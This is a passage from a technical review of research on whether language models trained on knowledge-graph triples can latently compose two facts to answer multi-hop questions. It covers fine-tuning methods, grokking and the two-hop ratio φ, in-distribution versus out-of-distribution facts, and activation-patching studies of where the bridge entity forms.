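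The results on the Countries dataset also do not fully fit this account. Correct answers require three-step paths, and path sums limited to shorter paths do poorly. The transformer still reached some accuracy after training on shorter walks. The study presents this as generalisation to longer paths, but the model may also have learned which tail entities are common.

The experiment most relevant to training on triples alone varied the maximum length of the walks on all five graphs. With a maximum length of one, the training text consists of separate triples in random order. Raising the maximum to five greatly improved accuracy, though on most graphs accuracy was slightly lower with very long walks. Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that the training text needs to contain paths for the model to reason well.

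The later study trained only on separate triples and still describes what its models do as reasoning. The two results are hard to compare directly, partly because the 2024 models had to rank a correct tail above every wrong entity in the graph, while the later ones chose from ten options.

### From a filled-in link to a two-hop answer

Wang, Tan and colleagues consider their task harder than answering a two-hop question, because a two-hop question names both relations, while their models have to work out which relations "grandfather" combines. If this were the only difference between the tasks, success at filling in missing links would be strong evidence that a model can also answer two-hop questions.

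The test triples are new, the random numbers hide the meaning of names, and in the made-up graphs every answer follows from the training triples. This design rules out some easy explanations, but a model can still find the answer without following the chain.

Multiple choice makes guessing easier because the nine wrong options are random entities, and most of them are usually of the wrong type. If the question is who performed "Imagine", it may be enough to identify the performers among the options. If performers make up 10% of all entities, a model that picks at random among the performers listed will be right 65% of the time. If they make up 2%, it will be right 91% of the time. Random numbers don't prevent this, because the model can learn an entity's type from the triples in which it appears.

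The made-up graphs have the same weakness, since their generator deliberately gives entities types. A model can also guess by popularity, because correct tails are often entities with many links, while a random wrong option usually has few. Neither study reports a baseline that predicts the tail from the relation alone, which would show how well a model can score using only types and popularity. Guessing by type helps less in the 2024 study because its models choose from all entities, but common tails still have an advantage.

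Guessing by type could also explain why performance in the table above improved with more relations, even though many of the added relations played no part in any rule. Wang, Tan and colleagues think the extra relations help the model separate real rules from accidental correlations. But with the number of triples fixed, more relations also mean fewer possible tails for each one, which makes random wrong options easier to reject.

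A model can even use the head entity without composing two facts. A 2026 talk on the study by Wang, Tan and colleagues gives the example of two universities, Princeton and Rutgers. Suppose the training data include the facts that both are in New Jersey, that New Jersey is in the United States and that Princeton is in the United States. The model can then place Rutgers in the United States because Rutgers resembles Princeton, without using the fact that New Jersey is in the United States.

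A test for this could remove New Jersey's country from the training data but keep the countries of its universities. If the model follows the chain, it should then do worse on Rutgers, but if it relies on the resemblance to Princeton, it should do about as well as before. Neither study reports such a test.

If the model does follow the rule, it has had many examples to learn from. In the standard made-up graph, 50,000 deducible training triples share 50 rules, or about 1,000 per rule, though some lose part of their supporting chain when the program samples the training triples. Even the lowest setting has about 200 per rule. The slide with the Princeton example also describes the pattern as "Repeated many times in training data!"

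Performance improved with the share of deducible triples, which suggests that practice with them helps. This is probably the study's best evidence that the models learn something about the rules, but it isn't conclusive, because more deducible triples also give the model more information about which tails the tested relations usually have. The lowest share was 10%, so the study doesn't show what happens without any deducible triples.

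For most two-hop questions, the training data contain no single relation that stands for the combination of the two hops. With 100 relations, there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and 50 rules that each match one pair to a single relation cover at most 0.5% of them.

Real graphs can have the same gap. *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) takes the ten most frequent chains of two relations in FB15k-237 and asks for the final entity without naming the bridge entity or training on the combined relation. To prevent shortcuts, it removes every test pair that a single training triple links, which eliminates only 98 pairs and leaves 69,855. The start and end of these two-hop questions therefore almost never have a direct link in the training data, so practice at filling in links gives little direct help with answering them.

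*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) uses the two-graph task of Fu and colleagues. It reserves the term "general composition" for recalling two facts in turn with the same computations for every entity. Completing a named link doesn't test that ability, and a model can know both facts without having it. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but for a held-out group of people, they almost always failed to give the birthday of the person's friend.

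## From completing triples to answering questions: fine-tuning, random walks and prompts

Training only on triples doesn't expose a model to questions, so between 2020 and 2023 several groups trained such models further on questions about the same graph. Every group included two-hop questions, often more than 70,000, so their results don't show what a model can learn from triples alone. Some of the systems also write out the bridge entity or search for it, which makes the task much easier.

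Many of these studies use MetaQA, a set of template-based questions about films, such as "Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr?" Its graph has about 43,000 entities, nine relations and 135,000 triples. The 118,980 two-hop training questions fall into only 21 types, such as actor to film to language, so a model gets an average of more than 5,000 examples of each type.

### The question as a single relation

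In *Improving Multi-hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs using Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar (2020) build EmbedKGQA on top of ComplEx, the link predictor that CQD also uses. They first train ComplEx on the triples. In the second stage, the language model RoBERTa encodes the question, and a few added layers turn its output into a vector of the same kind as ComplEx's relation vectors. ComplEx uses this vector as the relation and ranks all entities as possible tails of (Laura Kerr, question, ?). Training for the second stage uses only questions, their starting entities and their answers.

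EmbedKGQA never produces a bridge entity, either as text or as a step in its calculation. In effect, it learns one new relation for each type of question, much as a graph might have a "grandfather" relation. With thousands of training examples per type, its top-ranked entity was correct for 98.8% of two-hop questions. But this result is little evidence that the model could combine two relations that no training question had combined.

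When Saxena and colleagues deleted half of the triples at random, EmbedKGQA still answered 91.8% of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 83.9% of one-hop questions. Accuracy probably stayed high partly because the training questions supply some of the deleted facts. In a separate one-hop test, they removed every triple that directly answered a validation question, along with any rewording of that question in the training set, and accuracy was only 29.9%. They report no such test for two-hop questions.

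### Training on both tasks at once

*Joint Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced BiNet, which keeps the two hops separate. BiNet turns the question into a sequence of relations, then follows that sequence using the same kind of search as CQD, with ComplEx scoring named candidates for the bridge entity.

BiNet also gets more supervision than EmbedKGQA. It learns from the answers and from a relation path for each type of question. Liu and colleagues infer these relation paths from the shortest paths between starting entities and answers, and add some true paths to the training data.

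Training minimises the errors on questions, triples and relation paths together, and both tasks use the same entity and relation vectors. Each task is meant to supply facts that the other lacks. For example, the graph may lack a release year for the film *A Song of Love*. If its director, Jean Genet, made only one film and a training question gives 1950 as the release year of his films, the model can learn the missing triple from that question.

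With half the triples, BiNet answered 92.8% of two-hop questions correctly, one point more than EmbedKGQA. With only 30% of the triples, BiNet answered 86.4% correctly and EmbedKGQA 81.2%. Most of that larger gain didn't require joint training, since EmbedKGQA reached 85.1% when Liu and colleagues filled in some missing triples before training it.

### KGT5: triples and questions as text

*Sequence-to-Sequence Knowledge Graph Completion and Question Answering* (Saxena, Kochsiek and Gemulla, 2022) introduced KGT5, a model that drops separate entity vectors. KGT5 has the same architecture as T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model in Google's T5 text-to-text family, but its training starts from random weights. To complete a triple, it is given "predict tail: barack obama | born in" and trained to output "united states". Each triple also provides a second training example, with the head as the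 target.

The same model then trains on questions. The input is "predict answer:" followed by the question, and the target is the name of the answer. Half of each batch still consists of triples, to limit overfitting. KGT5 never writes the bridge entity, so any composition it does is latent, although it has had all of MetaQA's two-hop training questions to practise on. (A final step favours answers near the starting entity in the graph, but this adds only 0.4 points on two-hop questions.)

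Saxena and colleagues trained KGT5 on half of MetaQA's graph and compared it with running the correct query on the same half. The query works only if a complete path to an answer remains. KGT5 did better on one-hop questions (75.0% against 67.7%) and three-hop questions (64.4% against 44.4%), but worse on two-hop questions (36.2% against 48.7%). The paper gives the two-hop shortfall as 8.2 points, but the difference between its two figures is 12.5.

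They also combined the two, using KGT5 only when a path-following program found no answer. On two-hop questions the combination scored 65.4%. The program, which matched the correct query, accounts for 48.7 points of this, so KGT5 must have supplied the other 16.7 from the 51.3% of questions whose path was broken. Its remaining 19.5 points came from questions whose path had survived. The same subtraction gives KGT5's accuracy for each number of hops:

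| Questions | Path survives in the graph | Path is broken |
|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 98.5% | 25.7% |
| Two-hop | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Three-hop | 72.5% | 57.9% |

KGT5 could recall almost every fact it had trained on, but it answered only 40% of two-hop questions whose facts were in its training graph. Its accuracy changed little when a fact on the path was missing from the graph, so many of its correct answers probably came from guessing likely answers. Guessing would also help explain why three-hop questions were easier. In the training data, they have about 13 correct answers each, compared with six for two-hop questions, and any one of them counts as correct.

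Accuracy also varied widely by question type. KGT5 correctly answered 77% of questions that go from a director to a film to its language, but only 9% of those that go from an actor to a film to another actor. Saxena and colleagues found that its accuracy was lowest when the starting entity and the answer were of the same type. This can't fully explain the variation, since it correctly answered 62% of questions that lead from one director to another. The number of plausible answers may also matter, because there are far fewer languages than actors.

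To find out how much completion training contributed, they fine-tuned ordinary T5-small on questions without training it on triples first. They tested it on WebQuestionsSP and ComplexWebQuestions, two sets of questions about Freebase.

| Training before the questions | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and other tasks (T5-small) | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Half of the graph's triples (KGT5) | 50.5% | 34.5% |
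| All of the graph's triples (KGT5) | 56.1% | 36.5% |

Completion training clearly helped, but the comparison isn't a clean ablation, because it replaces one kind of earlier training with another. WebQuestionsSP also mixes one-hop and two-hop questions, so the improvement may come largely from questions that need only one fact. On ComplexWebQuestions, running the correct query on half the graph scored 24.5%, and even T5-small, which hadn't trained on the graph, scored higher.

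Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022) give clearer evidence about the second hop in *SKILL*. They trained T5-large, which has about 800 million parameters, on MetaQA's triples for roughly 380 passes, then fine-tuned it on the questions to output only the answer. Training on triples raised one-hop accuracy from 24.5% to 71.5%, but two-hop accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.6%. Here too, a model not trained on the triples did better as questions got longer, reaching 42.3% on three-hop questions.

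### Soft prompts trained on random walks

Training a model to follow paths through the knowledge graph might help with the second hop even if training on single facts doesn't. Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023) tested this with T5-Large (770 million parameters) and T5-XXL (11 billion) in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*.

They first fine-tuned both models on about 95,000 triples from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia and Wikidata. In the running example, the input would be "Imagine ; performer" and the target "John Lennon". Half of the training examples were ordinary web text, to preserve the models' general language ability. Both models soon reproduced about 96% of the triples.

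They then froze the models' weights and trained soft prompts, each a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the input. Training adjusts these vectors directly, so they needn't correspond to any words. They trained one prompt, called the hopping prompt, on about 155,000 random walks through the graph. Each input contained the starting entity and both relations, as in "Imagine ; performer ; spouse", and the target was the whole path, "Imagine ; performer ; John Lennon ; spouse ; Yoko Ono".

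Misra and colleagues then used this training to answer questions in two ways:

- **Parse-then-Hop (PaTH)** runs the model twice. With a separate parsing prompt, the model turns the question into a starting entity and two relations. With the hopping prompt, it then turns these into a full path that ends in the answer.
- **MixHop** uses a single prompt, trained half on questions and half on random walks. The model reads the question and writes the full path in one run.

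For comparison, they also adapted SPoT, an existing method, by training the hopping prompt further on questions, again with the full path as output. All the methods had 72,759 two-hop training questions. The table gives the share of 6,768 test questions that each method answered with an exact match.

| Method | Output | T5-Large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no triples | answer | 10.0% | 12.9% |
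| Fine-tuning after triples | answer | 11.2% | 13.5% |
| Soft prompt, no triples | answer | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Soft prompt after triples | answer | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| SPoT | path | 7.2% | 20.0% |
| MixHop | path | 6.6% | 23.1% |
| PaTH | path | 8.6% | 29.4% |

Training on triples again did little to improve two-hop answers. PaTH scored more than twice as high as ordinary fine-tuning in the larger model, but lower in the smaller one. The smaller model also reproduced only 23% of unseen random-walk paths exactly, compared with 58% for the larger model.

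The random walks excluded the paths needed to answer the test questions. The number of excluded paths equals the number of validation and test questions, so the individual triples in those paths could apparently still appear in other walks. The test therefore largely measures whether the model can form new combinations of facts that it has already practised combining with other facts.

Misra and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts but probably couldn't chain them. Their one-hop results make this less certain. Even the fine-tuned XXL model correctly answered only 43.6% of one-hop questions in ordinary English. If the hops succeeded independently at that rate, about 19% of two-hop answers would be right, not far above the actual 13.5%. For T5-Large, the same estimate is 5% and the actual score was 11%. Much of the difficulty may have been in using an English question to retrieve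 facts the model had learned in another format. PaTH's parsing step removes that difficulty too.

### What writing the path changes

When a model writes out the path, as in a chain of thought, it answers a two-hop question by completing single triples. Once T5 has written "John Lennon ; spouse", the remaining step is almost the same completion it practised earlier. PaTH, MixHop and SPoT therefore don't test latent reasoning, unlike the methods that output only the answer.

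The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the random walks from the effect of writing the bridge entity, because every method that trained on walks also wrote the path. A fairer comparison would add a model that trains on walks but outputs only the answer, and another that learns to write paths from the questions alone.

A written path makes errors easier to locate. When asked for Harriet Hemings's maternal grandfather, SPoT correctly named her mother, Sally Hemings, but gave the wrong man as Sally's father, while PaTH got both right. But a plausible path doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. For a question about the nationality of John Bede Dalley's father, the three path-writing methods gave three different versions of the father's name, yet all answered "English" or "British".

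### Later tests without a written path

These systems are now mainly of historical interest. Much of the later work on answering questions over a graph uses the language model to guide a search instead of storing the triples in its weights. An early example, *Empowering Language Models with Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Question Answering* (2022), adds layers to T5 that walk through an external graph. In *Efficient Multi-Hop Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a language model writes the sequence of relations and a program follows it, with almost perfect accuracy on one- and two-hop questions. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to explore the graph itself. Such systems can be very useful, but they don't test whether a model can combine two facts stored in its own weights.

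*Grokking in the Wild* does test this, using the same 2WikiMultiHopQA data as Misra and colleagues. Its eight-layer transformer starts from random weights, trains on triples and two-hop facts together, and outputs only the answer. For composition questions, a language model helped expand the data to 800 triples and 5,000 inferred facts. Accuracy reached 93% on ID questions but only 7% on OOD questions. The 95–100% in the paper's abstract matches its results on comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country. Those require two lookups, neither of which depends on the other's result.

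More recently, Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on single new facts. The models were then asked two-hop questions that required a new fact followed by one they had already learned. Without chain of thought, they answered about 30% correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. An extra training term made a model's hidden state for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]" resemble its hidden state for the new country's name. This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71% without any two-hop training examples.

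## How many two-step examples a model must see, and about which facts

An experimenter using a made-up graph can set the number of two-hop training examples and choose which facts appear in them. With enough examples, an ordinary transformer learns to answer new two-hop questions without writing the bridge entity, but mainly for the facts that the examples cover. Adding more examples about the same facts doesn't help with other facts.

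### Long training and the ratio φ

Wang, Yue and colleagues measure the amount of two-hop training by a ratio:

φ = (two-hop training examples) / (ID triples)

Their graph has 38,000 ID triples, so φ = 7.2 means 273,600 two-hop examples. Each example has one ID triple as its second hop, so φ is also the average number of examples in which an ID triple is the second hop. φ can't go much above 19 here, because the tail of each triple is the head of about 19 other ID triples. A ratio of 7.2 therefore covers about 38% of the possible ID-ID chains.

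They trained an eight-layer transformer from random weights on these examples and all 40,000 triples. After about 14,000 steps (about 23 passes through the data), it answered over 99% of its training examples correctly, but its accuracy on unseen ID-ID questions had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training, that accuracy kept rising until it was almost perfect, after roughly 50 times as many steps. This is grokking, generalization that appears only long after a model has fitted its training data. On OOD-OOD questions, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps (more than 3,000 passes).

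A higher φ reduces the extra training a model needs, after fitting its training data, to answer unseen questions. At φ = 18, the model answered 96.7% of unseen ID-ID questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data, so it hardly needed the extra training. But at that φ, the training set contained about 95% of all ID-ID chains.

Earlier work had linked grokking to a critical amount of data. Wang, Yue and colleagues tested this by changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio φ at 9. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing stayed about the same, so they concluded that the ratio matters rather than the amount of data. However, the share of possible chains that the model saw could also explain the result. That share stayed at about 47%, because φ was fixed and every entity kept 20 outgoing triples.

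They explain the effect of φ by counting the items a model has to store. It can memorise every two-hop answer separately, which at φ = 7.2 takes 313,600 items, including the triples. Or it can store the triples and combine them, which takes at most two copies of each triple, one for each step, or 80,000 items. In the long run, weight decay should favour the solution that stores fewer items. At φ = 18, memorising takes 724,000 items and combining still takes at most 80,000, so combining has a larger advantage. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster, which fits this account. The account also predicts the OOD failure, since no training example rewards the model for storing a second copy of an OOD triple.

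Larger models needed fewer training steps but showed the same pattern. Giving each entity a two-token name, with tokens shared between entities, delayed ID generalization but did not prevent it. The same type of transformer did generalize to OOD facts, again after long training, when the task was to compare two entities on an attribute such as age. That comparison takes two independent lookups.

### Longer chains

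Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how the number of examples a model needs grows when a question has more than two hops, in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. Their larger graph has 20 relations and 500 entities, with 100 entities on each of five levels. Each relation leads from an entity to a random entity on the next level up. The facts and questions are in English, as in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model trains on all the facts and a random sample of the questions, and is tested on other questions from the same pool. The test questions are therefore ID, and the study doesn't address OOD facts.

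The table shows the smallest training set with which the model passed 80% accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 or fewer | 50% or less |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

Accuracy can rise abruptly with the number of training questions. The model scored 6.3% when trained on 1 million four-hop questions and 100% when trained on 2 million. On a smaller graph with ten relations, it needed 20,000 training questions for three hops and 80,000 for four.

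Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential. It is steep, but its exact form is less certain because they tested three chain lengths and widely spaced training sizes. They also didn't look for the smallest two-hop training set. The number of possible questions grows faster, by a factor of 20 per hop, so the share that the model needs to see falls.

A longer chain has more facts to combine, but it also allows more combinations of relations. To find out which of these increases the number of training questions a model needs, Yao and colleagues limited the first two relations of every four-hop question to one option each. The model then learned the task from 20,000 questions, although every answer still depended on four facts. The number of questions it needed rose quickly as they allowed more options, so longer chains require more training questions mainly because they allow more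 combinations of relations.

The order of training also affects how many examples a model needs. When the model first learned two-hop questions, then two- and three-hop questions together, and then four-hop ones, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped much less.

Yao and colleagues also argue that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops. When they altered hidden states in a trained four-hop model, they found that it looks up successive entities in successively higher layers. They also prove a lower bound:

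L ≥ k / (8pdH)

L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the number of bits in each stored number, d the number of values in a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. (An attention head is one of several units in a layer that each bring in information from earlier positions.) The proof goes as follows:

1. In the question about Jennifer, both relations come before her name, so the transformer processes them without knowing which entity will follow.
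2. Only four tokens remain from the name onward, and they can learn about the relations only through attention. The proof assumes that the entity doesn't affect where attention looks. Each head then passes at most one vector of d numbers to each of the four tokens, which makes 4LpdH bits over all layers.
3. Those bits have to lead to the right answer for any entity that might follow. They must therefore identify the whole function that the chain of relations computes, and 4LpdH bits can distinguish at most 2^(4LpdH) functions.
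4. For some sets of relations, the number of different functions grows exponentially with k. The number of bits must then grow in proportion to k, and so must L if the other quantities stay fixed.

For models of realistic size, this bound is extremely weak. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 values in each hidden state and 12 heads per layer, so with 16-bit numbers the denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem also requires k to be at least two less than the number of entities, so on a 500-entity graph the bound is never more than one layer. The theorem shows that depth can matter in principle, but the evidence that a four-hop question uses more layers than a two-hop one comes from the experiments on the trained model. The argument also relies on English word order and doesn't directly apply to symbolic questions such as (Imagine, performer, spouse), where the entity comes first.

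### Raising φ in real data

Question sets built from real text tend to have a low φ. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci) puts φ for 2WikiMultiHopQA at about 0.5, or one inferred fact for every two triples. It reports no late improvement from training on the original comparison questions.

Abramov and colleagues therefore used language models to add data. For composition questions, they began with 200 triples and 100 inferred facts. A language model turned the text into a graph, they added triples to it, and the language model wrote questions from paths through the larger graph. This raised φ to 6.25. For comparison questions, they increased the triples from 120 to 1,000 and the inferred facts from 60 to 8,000, which raised φ to 8. Some of the added facts were false. They argue that false facts can even help by pushing the model to rely on how facts connect, but they acknowledge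 the risk of overwriting true ones.

New triples are necessary because a sparse graph contains few chains. If each entity has b outgoing triples on average and the links are random, each triple can continue in about b ways. φ is then at most about b for two-hop questions and about b^(n−1) for n-hop questions. MetaQA's film graph has roughly three triples per entity, so φ would be at most about 3 for two-hop questions. This estimate is crude because a few entities in real graphs have very many links and can take part in far more chains.

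The added data raised accuracy on comparison questions with OOD facts from 59% to 96%. It raised OOD accuracy on composition questions only from 3% to 7%, compared with 93% on ID composition questions. Abramov and colleagues call a higher φ the most direct route to implicit reasoning, but for composition, their results support this only when the facts in the question have already appeared in other two-hop examples.

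They calculate φ separately for each relation and argue that every relation has to pass a threshold. But φ is an average, so it can be high for "spouse" even if some marriages appear in no two-hop example.

### Facts that never serve as a second hop

Ye and colleagues looked at individual facts. They used a graph of the same size as Wang, Yue and colleagues did, with the same φ of 7.2, and trained for up to three weeks.

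During training, the model first memorised its training examples, then learned to answer unseen ID-ID questions, and much later began to answer questions with an OOD fact in the first hop. It never learned to answer questions with an OOD fact in the second hop. Zhang and colleagues found the same sequence in their 2026 experiments.

To find out what the second hop requires, Ye and colleagues removed certain triples from the second-hop position of all training examples but left them in the first-hop position. In the running example, the model could still train on (John Lennon, spouse, birthplace), where the marriage is the first hop, but not on any question where it is the second. The model then failed on test questions like (Imagine, performer, spouse). Its accuracy on other questions didn't change. Both results held when the training data also stated the removed triples as single facts.

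Partway through the second phase, the model was also more accurate on questions whose second triple had appeared more often as the second hop. A higher φ raises the average number of such appearances, which helps explain why it speeds up learning.

A model trained only on two-hop examples, without any single triples, still learned to answer unseen ID-ID questions, although it took longer. Two-hop examples can therefore replace single triples, but the reverse wasn't true in these experiments.

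Models succeeded on questions with an OOD first hop when 80% of the triples were ID, but not when only 50% or 30% were. They also failed when Ye and colleagues did not include the ID triples as single facts in the training data. In ordinary knowledge-graph completion, every triple is OOD, so the third phase gives little reason to expect even partial success there.

With three-hop questions, the model could again use an OOD fact only in the first hop. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger model from Alibaba, went through the same three phases, although its accuracy fluctuated a lot in the last phase.

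### People whom the two-hop examples leave out

The graphs in these experiments mix ID and OOD facts about the same entities. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim and colleagues (2026) instead used English text and kept half of the entities out of all two-hop training examples.

The dataset covers 100,000 invented people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. Each person also has one friend and one enemy, who serve as the bridge in questions such as "When was Marcus Halloway's friend born?" The people are split into an exposed group and a held-out group of 50,000 each, and each person's friend and enemy belong to that person's own group. The training text includes five differently worded biographies of each person, but it contains two-hop statements only about the exposed group.

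Most of the models were GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), trained from random weights. Karmim and colleagues then fine-tuned them on one- and two-hop questions about 75% of the exposed people and tested them on the other 25% and on the held-out group. They compared nine kinds of additional training text. A two-hop statement could be an English sentence or a triple that joins two relations into one, such as (Marcus Halloway, friend.birthcity, Ashford), and it could name the bridge entity or leave it out.

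| Text added to the biographies | Exposed, one-hop | Exposed, two-hop | Held-out, one-hop | Held-out, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Single facts as triples | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge unnamed | 83% | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences, bridge named | 96% | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Two-hop triples, bridge unnamed | 96% | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Two-hop triples, bridge named | 97% | 2% | 37% | 2% |
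| Two-hop triples, both versions | 98% | 69% | 48% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences, both versions | 89% | 68% | 79% | 1% |
| Two-hop sentences and triples, both versions | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |
| All of the above | 98% | 71% | 80% | 1% |

No format helped with the held-out group. In some rows, the model had also forgotten many single facts about these people, probably because two-hop text made up 70% of each training batch. But forgetting can't explain the whole failure, because even when the model answered both one-hop questions about a held-out person correctly, its success rate on the two-hop question was zero to two decimal places. A Llama-style model of the same size gave the same result. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 774 million parameters, also stayed at 1% on held-out people when trained on biographies alone.

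Statements that named the bridge were useless by themselves because they gave practice only in one-hop predictions. In "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford," the model needs a single fact to predict "Delia Crane" from "Marcus Halloway's friend." By the time it has to predict "Ashford," it has already read Delia's name, so it again needs only one fact, her birthplace. The test requires the model to get from Marcus to Ashford without reading her name.

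Karmim and colleagues suggest that statements with a named bridge become helpful when combined with unnamed ones, but the evidence is mixed. Adding them to English sentences raised two-hop accuracy from 54% to 68% in GPT-2 but lowered it from 69% to 58% in the Llama-style model.

The 76% for exposed people is also weaker evidence of composition than it may seem. The fine-tuning data left out the people in the test, but the earlier training text had included two-hop statements about them, apparently with the same answers. A model that has read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" can later answer the question by recalling that statement, without recalling that the friend is Delia Crane. Both Wang, Yue and colleagues and Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the tested combinations out of training.

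Two further results suggest that the model recalled answers rather than combining facts. In the best-performing condition, it could name an exposed person's friend only 60% of the time, compared with 86% after training on biographies alone. When it knew both single facts, it answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, less than its overall 76%. A model that combines two facts should do better when it knows both. Karmim and colleagues conclude that their models probably learned associations specific to each person instead of a reusable rule.

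### Other ways to supply the missing practice

If what is missing is practice using a fact as the second hop, an experimenter can supply it directly. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared adding such practice with training for longer. The experiment used a transformer that shares weights between layers, which can eventually answer OOD-OOD questions, and the usual graph of 40,000 triples with φ = 18.

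Without extra examples, the model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but its OOD accuracy took over 1 million steps to settle. He and colleagues then added two-hop examples that each paired one OOD fact with one ID fact, so that the OOD facts appeared in both positions. They still left out the test questions that paired two OOD facts. With the added examples, the model reached a similar result within 300,000 steps. Under the definitions used here, these examples turn the OOD facts into ID facts. The faster result suggests that two-hop examples and long training can partly replace each other, at least in a model that shares weights between layers.

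The two-hop skill didn't transfer fully to new facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned the trained models on 2,000 new triples, along with some of the old triples and two-hop examples built from them. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first hop when an old one came second, but they failed when the new fact came second, even though they had identified the bridge entity correctly. Fixing this took another long period of training or many more examples about the new facts. The model that had trained for over 1 million steps without extra examples did no better here than the one that had received extra examples.

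In another variant, He and colleagues added examples with OOD facts only in the second position. Accuracy on the original OOD questions again rose late in training, as in grokking, but the model's middle layers didn't contain the correct bridge entity. This model couldn't combine new facts with old ones, even when the new fact came first. A late rise in accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to compose.

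Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, gave OOD facts the missing practice without putting them into two-hop examples. They used a standard transformer and repeated each triple with a meaningless placeholder in front. For (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono), the model reads the placeholder, "John Lennon" and "spouse", and predicts "Yoko Ono". The placeholder moves "spouse" to the third position, which it also occupies in the two-hop question (Imagine, performer, spouse). It moves "John Lennon" to the position of "performer", where the model must identify the bridge entity when answering a two-hop question.

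On a graph with 200 entities, 20 relations and 4,000 triples, OOD accuracy rose late in training and reached 100%. Without the repeated triples, it stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the training data to see which were necessary:

- When only the OOD triples appeared with the placeholder, the model failed on OOD questions. The ID triples had to appear in the new format too.
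- When only some of the OOD triples appeared with the placeholder, the model succeeded on only some of the OOD questions.
- When the training data contained no two-hop examples at all, the model failed on both ID and OOD questions.

Karmim and colleagues call exposure to two-hop text necessary for composition. The placeholder result shows that this claim is too strong for individual facts, since these OOD facts never appeared in a two-hop example. It may still hold for entities. The small graph is split by fact, so almost every entity acts as a bridge in some training example. Karmim and colleagues' held-out people never act as bridges in training, and Venuto and Venuto didn't test that situation.

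Their method also worked less well on the full graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. OOD accuracy began to rise much later and hadn't reached 100% when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that longer training would close the gap, but they lacked the computing power to check. When only some of the OOD triples appeared with the placeholder on this graph, the model didn't generalize to OOD questions at all.

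## Where the intermediate entity forms inside the model and why the second step fails

Accuracy alone can't show why a model fails when it has to use an OOD fact as the second hop. The model may not find the bridge entity, or it may find it but fail to complete the second hop. To tell these apart, researchers read and alter the model's hidden states. Small transformers trained on made-up graphs usually form the bridge entity and fail afterwards. The evidence from pretrained models is more mixed.

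### Reading and swapping hidden states

The logit lens shows which token a hidden state would produce if the model stopped at that layer. It converts a state from an earlier layer into token scores the same way the model converts its final state. If "John Lennon" gets the highest score, the state is decodable as John Lennon, but this doesn't show that later layers use that information.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a hidden state to produce its answer. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and then run the remaining layers. If the output changes, the state at that place affects the answer.

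Causal tracing applies this test across many layers and positions to find which internal states affect the answer. In the version that Wang, Yue and colleagues used, the second run replaces one input token, such as the relation "performer", with another that changes the answer. They then copy the state at that token's position from the second run into the first. The causal strength of that state is the fraction of examples in which this changes the prediction.

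### The two-hop circuit

Wang, Yue and colleagues traced 300 training examples through their eight-layer transformer, with φ = 9. After grokking, the model handles (Imagine, performer, spouse) as follows:

1. Up to layer 5, the model retrieves John Lennon at the position of "performer".
2. Meanwhile, the position of "spouse" simply keeps the relation. Changing "Imagine" or "performer" in the input doesn't affect its state at layer 5.
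3. Above layer 5, the model combines the two states, retrieves the second fact and produces "Yoko Ono" at the position of "spouse".

The second half of this circuit forms during grokking. When the model has just fitted its training data, the bridge entity is already decodable at the first relation's position, but altering the state that encodes it hardly affects the answer. The model has probably memorised most two-hop answers by then as direct associations with the three input tokens. With further training, altering the bridge state affects the answer considerably more, and the second relation becomes easier to decode at its own position in layer 5.

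Layer 5 looks the same on questions made of OOD facts. The bridge entity appears at the position of the first relation, and the second relation appears at its own position. These are the two inputs needed to look up the second fact, yet the model never gives the right answer.

### Why the upper layers have no copy of an OOD fact

Wang, Yue and colleagues explain this failure with their storage argument. At φ = 7.2, the model has to store at most 80,000 items to compose and 313,600 to memorise. The circuit for composing needs all 40,000 triples in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of every triple that serves as a second hop in training.

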